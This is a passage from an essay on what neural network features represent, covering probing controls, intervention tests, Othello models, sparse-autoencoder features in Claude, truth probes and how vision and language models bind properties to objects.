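Another control is to probe an untrained network. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could identify parts of speech surprisingly well from the activations of networks with random weights, if the probes had plenty of training data. An untrained network's activations still depend on which word it received, and the probe itself can learn that "table" is usually a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that people have taken a probe's success as a sign of several different things, including the quality of the network's representations and how easily information can be read from them.

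Information also doesn't determine what counts as an error, as the frog's detector showed. *Use and usability* (2026) describes someone wearing prisms that shift everything she sees, so that she reaches too far to the left for objects. Her visual states carry just as much information about where things are as anyone else's, because each shifted position corresponds to a real one. If those states misrepresent where things are, it must be because of how she uses them.

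### Whether the network uses the information

We can test whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information and seeing how the output changes. Harding's ideal experiment makes every plausible probe's predictions about the property less certain while preserving information about other properties. For the network to count as using the information, its output must then get worse in the way we would expect from losing it.

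Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about number changes both probabilities to 50 per cent, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead makes "was" 99 times as likely as "were", it may perform worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the experiment has probably interfered with tense.

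*Amnesic Probing* (2020) ran an experiment of this kind on BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. The experiment trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear probe could find the property. BERT recovered the right word about 94 per cent of the time with its activations intact, and about 62 per cent without the directions for broad parts of speech. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy only to about 90 per cent, so the drop was not just due to general damage.

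Probes could also find where phrases began and ended, yet deleting that information made no noticeable difference to BERT's accuracy. BERT's activations therefore carried information that BERT hardly used for this task, so a probe's high score does not reliably show what a network uses.

Harding has two reservations about the deletion method. It may not remove all the information, because more complicated probes can sometimes recover what linear ones cannot. It may also remove more than we intended, because one direction can carry information about several properties. No experiment can check every property, but we can at least train probes for the most likely alternatives and see whether their readings stay the same after the deletion.

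Joshi and colleagues argue that each kind of evidence supports only limited claims, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not represent refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested, but they may not be *the* mechanism of refusal or work the same way on new prompts. Barez and colleagues add that a direction controlling refusal may be only one of several structures that do so.

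### Whether the pattern can misrepresent

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake the model makes. Suppose BERT judges that "John danced waltzes across the room" is ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this supports the explanation. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it, because if BERT had no representation of parts of speech, there would be nothing to correct.

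*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates these tests and makes this one easier to pass. Its version requires only that we can make the network more likely to mistake an input that lacks a property for one that has it, by copying in activations from an input that has the property. Passing this version shows that researchers can cause an error, but not that any of the network's own errors arise this way, and Harding included the test to explain those errors. Harding also points out that copying activations between inputs assumes that the network represented the source input correctly.

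| Test | Experiment | Supporting result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe, then compare it with random labels and an untrained network | The probe does well on new inputs and clearly better than in the comparisons | The network carries the information but never uses it |
| Use | Remove the property and keep others fixed | Output gets worse in the way the property predicts | The change removed a related property as well |
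| Misrepresentation | Correct the property on an input the network gets wrong | Output improves in the way the property predicts | The change helped by another route |

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state must play a causal role in the behaviour. The ability to misrepresent is not one of the conditions. Yetman says "robust" where others say "successful" because a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

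That is a good reason not to define representation by success. But we can say that the traveller misused an accurate map only because we already know what the map is supposed to show. With a network, we have to work this out from how it uses its states. Harding sets a standard by stipulating a task and a measure of how well the network performs it. The network's mistakes are then relative to a task that people chose, much as a cash register that prints "13" is wrong only by the standards of its makers and users. Training might provide a standard that doesn't depend on our choice, though Harding observes that models go through several stages of training with different goals, and that we often test them on tasks they weren't trained for.

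### The Othello network

Experiments on the board game Othello provide unusually good evidence because we know exactly what there is to represent. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. It received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules, yet it predicted an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. This copy predicted an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the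 time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights. Training accounts for that difference. Even without training, the more complex probes were right on nearly three squares in four, presumably because the activations still showed which squares had been played.

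To test whether the network used the information the probes read, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probes read one disc as having the opposite colour. They then compared the network's favoured moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two sets differed by an average of 2.68 moves without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach. The network could therefore respond correctly to positions absent from its training games, which is hard to explain if it was looking up memorised games.

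During these interventions, the network's state does not match the moves it has received. If the state represents the board, then it misrepresents the board, which is enough to pass Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the test. To apply Harding's version, we would have to look at illegal moves the network makes without intervention and see whether correcting its internal state prevents them. This network made so few illegal moves that a less skilled one would be a better subject, such as the one Li and colleagues trained on championship games, which chose an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time.

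A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg helped identify which property of the discs the network encodes. They trained linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. In the later layers, these probes were more than 99 per cent accurate. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two labels, so both describe the same information. But a linear probe can read that information from the network's state as "mine" or "yours", which suggests that "mine" is closer than "black" to what the state represents.

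It is harder to say whether the state represents a board at all. The moves determine the position, so "the disc on E4 is mine" is true exactly when the input is a list of moves with a certain complicated property. No experiment that varies the moves can change one of these without changing the other, and most of the games never took place on a physical board. Harding allows that when we cannot control for one property while changing another, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. There may likewise be no fact about whether the frog represents food or small dark moving things. For Othello, the indeterminacy is fairly harmless, since a position in the game is abstract anyway.

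In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a more specific doubt by training Othello models a little further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, yet they allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The models may therefore group positions by which moves can come next, and give less weight to discs that don't affect those moves. The experiment tests what a model learns easily with more training, so it does not refute the finding that changing a disc changes the predicted moves. But it does suggest that when discs don't affect the next move, a probe may find more information about them than the network uses.

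### The bridge, the name and the next word

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million dictionary elements. The team labelled one of these "Golden Gate Bridge" because it was active when the text mentioned the bridge, whether in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian or several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

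"Scaling Monosemanticity" held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value. Asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it is weak evidence about what the feature represents. Harding warns that pushing activations far outside their usual range may produce strange behaviour that is a poor guide to their normal role. The reply could also come from a feature that makes the model write about the bridge without representing it.

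There are at least four things the feature might be about. For each, we can say what result would count against it.

| What the feature might be about | What would count against this |
|---|---|
| The English name | Photographs without words, or texts in Greek, activate it |
| Texts and pictures on the subject of the bridge | Changing it alters what the model says is true of the bridge, while the model still identifies the subject of the passage correctly |
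| The next token | It affects answers in which no likely next token has to do with the bridge |
| The bridge itself | It is just as active for a similar-looking bridge that the text or picture clearly identifies as a different one |

Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to photographs of the bridge and to its name in other languages, which rules out the English name as what the feature represents. To separate the other candidates, we could replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and ask the model which city the bridge is in. If the answer changes from San Francisco to New York, the feature does more than bring up a word. The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, also a red suspension bridge, is a good comparison for the last row.

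Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did a similar experiment in 2025 with a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Before it answered, features that they had labelled "Texas" were active, as were others that made "Austin" more likely as the next word. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore contributed to the answer in a way that makes sense if they stand for the state. They were not just a preparation to say "Texas", since neither state's name was the next word in either case. The features that favoured "Austin" are better candidates for being about the next token.

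This is good evidence of use, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment also doesn't show whether the feature represents the state of Texas or the role that "Texas" plays in American texts, because the two go together in a body of texts where all the facts are correct.

A label that fits is much weaker evidence of what a feature represents than an intervention is. Researchers often have a language model write a label for each dictionary element, then score the label by how well it predicts when the element is active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to transformers with random weights, and the labels scored about as well as they did for trained networks. Random networks still respond differently to different tokens, so an element may be active mainly for the word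 "bridge", and a label that mentions this word will predict the element's activity well. Joshi and colleagues say such labels can distinguish the texts that activate a feature from those that don't without showing what the feature does.

### Reference from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to messages between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting their replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it cannot work out useful advice, even if it can produce a reply of the right kind.

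The argument combines a prediction about ability with a claim about reference. The prediction has held up poorly, since language models trained on far more text than the octopus heard often give useful practical advice. But the claim about reference could be true even of a system that always gave the right answer. If the octopus would have heard exactly the same things had the island's bears been mechanical, we need some reason to say that its states are about real bears.

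Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that the states of a language model get their meaning from their roles in relation to each other. Harding observes that this may be enough for representing properties of words and sentences, but that representing things in the world requires either a separate account of reference or roles that extend outside the model. Ellie Pavlick adds a causal account. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words refer because the model belongs to the right sort of linguistic community. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" are connected to him only through a long chain of other people's words, yet they still talk about him.

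The last comparison is strong, but it may leave out the role of intentions. On the usual account of such chains, a person who picks up a name intends to use it for whatever others use it for. If a model has no such intentions, it may reproduce the name "Aristotle" without referring to anyone, as a photocopier does. Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal also concerns the words a model produces, and the model's internal features might not inherit the reference of those words.

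Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think a model's task has to involve the world. They suggest that later stages of training, which reward a model for more than predicting text, may provide such tasks. If people reward true answers about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature's connection with the actual bridge helps explain why the model gets rewarded, much as the detector's connection with flies explains how frogs got fed. This is the most promising of these proposals because it gives the feature a standard it can fail to meet. But people usually reward answers they believe to be true, so if they all share a mistake about the bridge, training will favour the mistake.

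Another answer is that language models represent language, not the world. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that if we treat a language model as we would a scientist's model, it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed. This may be right about the model as a whole, considered as something people made for a purpose, without settling what its parts represent. For example, a model of appropriate writing about cities may work by having parts that stand for cities.

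Arguments about text alone apply less directly to the bridge feature, because Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on pictures too. Light from the bridge produced some of the photographs, so the feature has a causal link to the bridge that does not pass through anyone's words. The octopus is therefore a poor analogy for a model that processes images, though it is still a close one for a model trained only on text.

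### An inner object, a vehicle or a way of being modified

Suppose the bridge feature is active while Claude processes a sentence. We can describe this in terms that match three of the theories of perception.

A neural network can use a feature without anything in it being aware of the feature. Engineers say that one layer "writes" to a stream of activations and that later layers "read" from it, which encourages the idea that the feature is an inner object the network inspects. But to "read" here is only to multiply the activations by a table of numbers and add the results. The feature also lacks the qualities of its supposed object, such as being red or a mile long, whereas sense-data were introduced to have such qualities.

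A network might still detect some of its own states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reported one and named the concept correctly in about a fifth of the trials. Williams and colleagues report a criticism by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that the results show the model can detect a change but do not show that it has direct access to which concept was added. Even if it did, a network that can report on its bridge feature need not use that ability to process sentences about the bridge, just as a woman who can notice that her vision is blurred does not normally see the wall by noticing her vision.

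We might instead say that the feature is a vehicle whose content includes the bridge. This fits how researchers explain particular results. In the Dallas experiment, the model answered "Sacramento" because researchers had replaced internal states that stood for Texas with ones that stood for California. We can use this explanation to predict what should happen if we put in features for Georgia, which we couldn't do with only a list of activations. We need a theory of content to say why the internal states stand for Texas, but researchers can test much of the explanation without settling on one.

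The remaining possibility is to say that the network is modified in a certain way, so that it processes the sentence "Golden-Gate-ly". An adverbialist can point out that a direction is not a separate part of the network, as a neuron is. We can describe a ship's velocity by its northward and eastward components, or by its components in two other directions, and it would be odd to ask which components are really in the ship. Dictionary elements seem similar, since autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations in different ways. This is much less puzzling if features are ways of describing one complex state than if they are separate items that can be counted.

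The comparison with the ship is limited because a network's later layers respond to some directions much more than to others, whereas nothing about the ship makes one pair of directions better than another. This gives us a reason to prefer certain descriptions of the network, though perhaps no single description is best. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and think the best division may depend on what we want to explain.

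The adverbial and representational descriptions are both compatible with all the experiments. A way in which the network is modified can also be a vehicle of content, just as a knot is a way in which a rope is tied and can also be a reminder of something. The two descriptions conflict only if the adverbialist claims not to need content. She then has to explain why a state that leads to "Sacramento" when the question was about Dallas is a mistake and not merely a different state. She could appeal to success conditions, as D'Ambrosio does for perception, but the network's "Golden-Gate-ly" state would have those conditions because of its training or use, which is also what most people who call the state a vehicle say.

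Someone who agrees with Kriegel that a network without consciousness gets its content only from conscious states can accept the experiments too. No probe or intervention could prove her wrong, because her claim is about where a feature's content comes from, not what the feature does. She would still need Harding's tests to tell good interpretations from bad ones. For example, someone who interpreted the Texas features as being about Dallas would wrongly predict what happens when those features are replaced.

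### Chalmers's proposal to look for attitudes

A state can be true or false only if it represents that something is the case, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. A bridge feature does not do this, whatever it is about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers have concentrated too much on concepts. We explain people by their attitudes to propositions, such as what they believe and want, and he thinks we should look for such attitudes in AI systems. Finding features for "house" and "fire" in a network does not show whether it represents that the house is on fire. If it does, we would still need to find out whether the network treats this as a fact or as a goal.

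Chalmers's main challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build a system that keeps a running record of another system's important attitudes, listing what it takes to be true, how confident it is and what it is trying to bring about. He does not assume that these states are conscious or exactly like human beliefs. He reviews probes, sparse autoencoders and the reasoning that models write out, and finds that each falls short. He also looks to theories of content, since logging thoughts requires principles for deciding what a state is about.

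The search for beliefs in language models shows how hard it is to establish what a feature represents. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often failed on new kinds of statement. For example, probes trained on ordinary sentences did badly on sentences containing "not". A probe that had found the model's belief that Paris is in France should also classify "Paris is not in France" as false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built more varied sets of statements and intervened on the model's activations, which changed whether the model treated a statement as true.

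Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for counting a state as a belief. The state should be accurate about matters the model could be expected to know, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model. They think a state can meet these standards to different degrees, so whether a model has beliefs may have no simple answer. Only the last standard corresponds to one of Harding's tests. The others reflect the fact that a belief is connected to other beliefs, which Chisholm discovered when he tried to define Jones's expectation of his aunt by itself.

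None of the four standards by itself separates believing from wanting. A belief and a desire can both be about a house being on fire, so a probe for "the house is on fire" might respond to either. Interventions could help distinguish them. Strengthening a belief that the house is on fire should make a system that wants to protect people call for help, while strengthening a desire for the house to burn might make it look for matches. But each prediction depends on assumptions about the system's other attitudes, so researchers would have to test groups of attributions together.

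It is also unclear how a network could represent a proposition. In the Othello work, separate probes read separate squares, and the researchers combine the readings into a board. If features for "red", "green", "square" and "circle" are all active at once, they don't determine which colour goes with which shape, and Jackson's list of adverbs had the same problem. We need to know the pairing before we can write a proposition in the log.

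## How networks keep properties with the right objects

We can state Jackson's pairing problem exactly for a neural network, because the network's state is a list of numbers.

### Adding and multiplying features

Suppose a network has one axis each for red, green, square and circle, in that order, so that a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). If the network simply adds up the objects in a scene, the two scenes from Jackson's objection come out like this:

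Wednesday (red square, green circle): (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Thursday (red circle, green square): (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The sums are the same, so later layers that receive only the sum must give the same output for both scenes. Adding features therefore fails in the same way as joining adverbs with "and". We can still infer that something is red, because the first number is above zero.

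Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe any scene with a list of the properties that occur anywhere in it and a list of its objects, each defined by its combination of properties. The list of objects determines the list of properties, because a scene that contains a red square contains something red, but different lists of objects can share the same list of properties. Their subject is computer vision, but these two facts correspond to the inference and the distinction that Jackson asked adverbialists to preserve. If Wednesday's and Thursday's scenes are equally likely, learning which objects are present gives us one bit of information, while learning which properties are present gives none.

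In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a code that can preserve both. His "tensor product" multiplies every number for one property by every number for the other. Let red be (1, 0) and green (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The product of red and square is then a grid with a 1 where the red row meets the square column and 0 everywhere else. The product of green and circle has its 1 where the green row meets the circle column. Adding the products for the objects in each scene gives:

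| | Wednesday: square | Wednesday: circle | Wednesday: row sum | Thursday: square | Thursday: circle | Thursday: row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two grids differ, so later layers can distinguish the scenes. The red row adds up to 1 in both, so we can still infer that something is red. We can also look along the red row to find the red thing's shape, which is square on Wednesday and circular on Thursday.

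Smolensky's method stores the same four numbers as a network with separate axes for red-square, red-circle, green-square and green-circle, which correspond to the fused adverbs. But it also gives a rule for producing each number from a colour and a shape. One calculation therefore finds red things of any shape, including shapes that have never occurred with red before. If each combination had its own unrelated code, the network would have to learn case by case which combinations were red.

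The code would represent two red squares the same way as a single red square that the network encoded twice as strongly, with a 2 in one cell. The grid also has no place for a colour without a shape, such as the blackness that Grzankowski's observer sees in a dark room, unless we add a column for "no shape".

### Pairing colours and shapes in images

OpenAI trained its 2021 model CLIP to turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the image and caption match. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects and had it choose between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". It chose correctly between 50 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the set of images, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

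CLIP therefore behaves as if it used the additive code, but its embeddings contain more information than that code would. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the colour of a particular object from the image embeddings alone or the caption embeddings alone. On combinations absent from the training data, the probes were at least 95 per cent accurate for images and 99 per cent for captions. Applying a single linear transformation to the caption embeddings, trained using swapped captions, then raised CLIP's own accuracy to between 94 and 97 per cent. Most of the information about which colour belonged to which object was therefore already in the embeddings, but CLIP failed to use it when comparing images with captions. The researchers suggest that CLIP did not learn to align this information across images and captions because it could match most of them just by detecting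 which things were present.

One of their controls gives reason for caution about the probes. They trained other encoders only to recognise which properties were present, without assigning them to objects. Probes on those encoders still identified the right property 66 per cent of the time for images and 85 per cent for captions. So a probe can do fairly well even on a network that wasn't trained to match properties to objects, and CLIP's results for captions are less impressive than they first look.

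Pairing properties with objects also becomes harder when a scene contains more objects. Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, on images of 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. The model divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, as well as a summary of the whole image. The best probe of the summary recovered 48.5 per cent of the information about which objects were present, while a probe of the patches recovered 92.2 per cent.

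Patches can preserve the pairing by keeping the objects separate. One patch may carry the numbers for red and square, and another the numbers for green and circle. Sellars similarly replied to Jackson that the woman has two sensings, each with its own properties.

DINOv2's summary has to fit everything into one list of numbers. Linear probes recovered less than 1 per cent of the information about objects that the list of properties left open, while probes that could multiply numbers together recovered 38 per cent. In Smolensky's code the multiplication is already done, so a linear probe could read each cell directly. Whatever reads DINOv2's summary seems to have to do the multiplication itself. A restricted probe, which extracts some numbers associated with red and some associated with square and measures how well they match, did nearly as well as the unrestricted multiplying probe.

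If patches preserve pairings by keeping objects apart, averaging the patches should make the pairings harder to recover. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. Each image contained a small target among 10 to 50 other objects, and a probe had to name the target's colour and shape. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the number of objects with each colour and each shape unchanged. A probe that read the average of the patches got both versions right 3.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing. A probe that learned which patches to weight most heavily got both right 93.5 per cent of the time.

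Pairing does not explain all of this difference. When every object was black and only the target's shape mattered, the average still scored only 59 per cent, against 94 for the selective probe. A small target changes few of the 729 patches, so it hardly affects their average. On ordinary photographs, Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two things of the same kind, such as two animals. The selective probe got both colours right 17 per cent of the time, and the average about 4 per cent. Even a probe given the objects' locations scored only 33 per cent, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

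Models that describe images in words make similar mistakes. In a 2024 experiment that Huang and colleagues report, a model describing one block of a grid puzzle wrote "a triangle with an X inside", which combined elements of two neighbouring blocks. It made far fewer such errors when given the blocks as separate images. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, had models point to objects by giving their coordinates, and found that training them to do this on new tasks eliminated their binding errors. People may solve the problem similarly, by attending to one object at a time. But models need special training to point in this way, and *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) still calls attribute binding "a persistent bottleneck".

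### Tags in language models

The problem arises in language models whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. Suppose Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify Bob's city, a model has to connect him with Thailand, not France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the larger models in two families do this with tags called binding IDs. Each tag is a pair of matching vectors. The model adds one to its state for a name and the other to its state for a country. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

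To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many examples, then used that difference to swap the tags inside the model LLaMA-30B. The table shows the proportion of answers that agreed with the original text.

| Change to the model's state | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
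| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Make both changes with random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags changed the model's answers to Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. The model therefore uses the tags. Tags also carry over between tasks. With three people and three countries, tags taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent by chance. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

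Adding tags might seem to bring back the problem with sums. It does not, because the model adds them to words in different positions. If t₁ and t₂ are the two tags, a description of Wednesday's scene produces four states:

red + t₁, square + t₁, green + t₂, circle + t₂

For Thursday's scene, "circle" has t₁ and "square" has t₂, so the set of states is different. If the model added all four states together, it would get red + green + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂ on both days and lose the pairing again.

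A tag works much like the variable in "there is an x such that x is red and x is square". In principle, any number of properties and relations could share one tag, as a solution to Dinges's many-relations problem requires. The tag is not red or square, and it does not stand for a particular thing until the model attaches it to something.

Tags vary continuously, unlike the letters we use as variables. When Feng and Steinhardt made two tags very similar, the model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as if it could no longer distinguish the objects. This fits Boleda's argument in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) that these models combine graded representations with ones that behave almost like symbols.

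Later work has tried to establish what the tags encode. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a common finding is that they encode order. If a text says that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, a model can answer a question about box B by retrieving the second fruit. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing this order information attached an entity to a different attribute. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, found that order is reliable only near the beginning and end of a text. For items in the middle, models also rely on the paired word and on a more direct pointer to the answer.

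Researchers also need to check that a swap does not depend on the names they used to estimate the tags. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this by estimating the tags from half of the names and testing the swap on the other half.

Separate positions help less when two facts involve the same word. If Alice prepares food and Bob consumes food, the state at the word "food" may have to carry both facts. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models can store information about two entities at a single position, with one "slot" for the current entity and another for the previous one. But the models tested made only limited use of the slot for the previous entity. Newer models succeed at a task that exposes this limitation, so they may have a better mechanism.

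### Who did what to whom

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words, so a model can't distinguish them by summing word features. It has to pair each person with a role. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The study compared each model's internal state for a sentence like the first with its states for a variant that reversed the roles and a variant that kept them but changed the grammar ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). In all four models, the original was closer to the sentence with the roles reversed, whereas people judged it more similar to the sentence with the same meaning.

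This shows that grammar affects the models' states more than roles do, but the states could still encode roles. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences assigned the same roles, based on the difference between a model's states for the two sentences. Most were less than 60 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These low scores may be partly due to the method. Suppose a model marked the roles perfectly, with 1 for one assignment and −1 for the other. The difference between two sentences' values would be 0 if the roles matched and 2 or −2 if they did not. A linear classifier splits these differences at a single point, and no point separates 0 from both 2 and −2.

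The attention heads gave a clearer result, with a classifier that used a single head in BERT reaching 79 per cent accuracy. In that head, the attention weight from the verb was higher for the person who acted than for the person acted upon in most of the sentence structures. For comparison, about 70 per cent of people rated sentences with matching roles as more alike than sentences with reversed roles, without being asked to work out the roles. The pairing was again easier to find in connections between positions than in one state for the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses this head when it predicts words.

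### Whether the structure is content

A state can meet both of Jackson's demands without containing anything coloured. Nothing in Smolensky's grid is red or square, and nobody has to be aware of the grid. An adverbialist could say that a person senses redly when the red row of such a grid contains a positive number, and red-squarely when there is a positive number where that row meets the square column. Anyone who senses red-squarely then also senses redly, and Wednesday's way of sensing differs from Thursday's. We don't know whether human brains use this code.

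An intentionalist can describe the same grid as a vehicle whose structure matches that of its content. But the structure does not determine the content. If the first row stood for green and the second for red, Wednesday's grid would stand for Thursday's scene, a green square and a red circle, with every number in the same place. To know which scene the grid represents, we also need to know, for example, what normally causes activity in the first row or how later layers use it. An adverbialist who denies that the grid has content can accept all of this as an account of how a complicated way of sensing arises and what it leads to.

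A model can report every property correctly but pair them wrongly, for example by reporting a red circle and a green square when the picture shows a red square and a green circle. Such mistakes may favour the intentionalist less than they seem to, because the mistake may not be in the state that holds the pairing. In CLIP, the embeddings mostly encode the correct pairing, and the mistake occurs when the model compares the image with the caption. Chisholm similarly located perceptual error in what a person takes a thing to be, not in how she senses.

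Passing Harding's test for misrepresentation would require a case in which swapping the tags corrects a wrong answer. In Feng and Steinhardt's main experiment, swapping the tags instead caused a model that was almost always right to give wrong answers.
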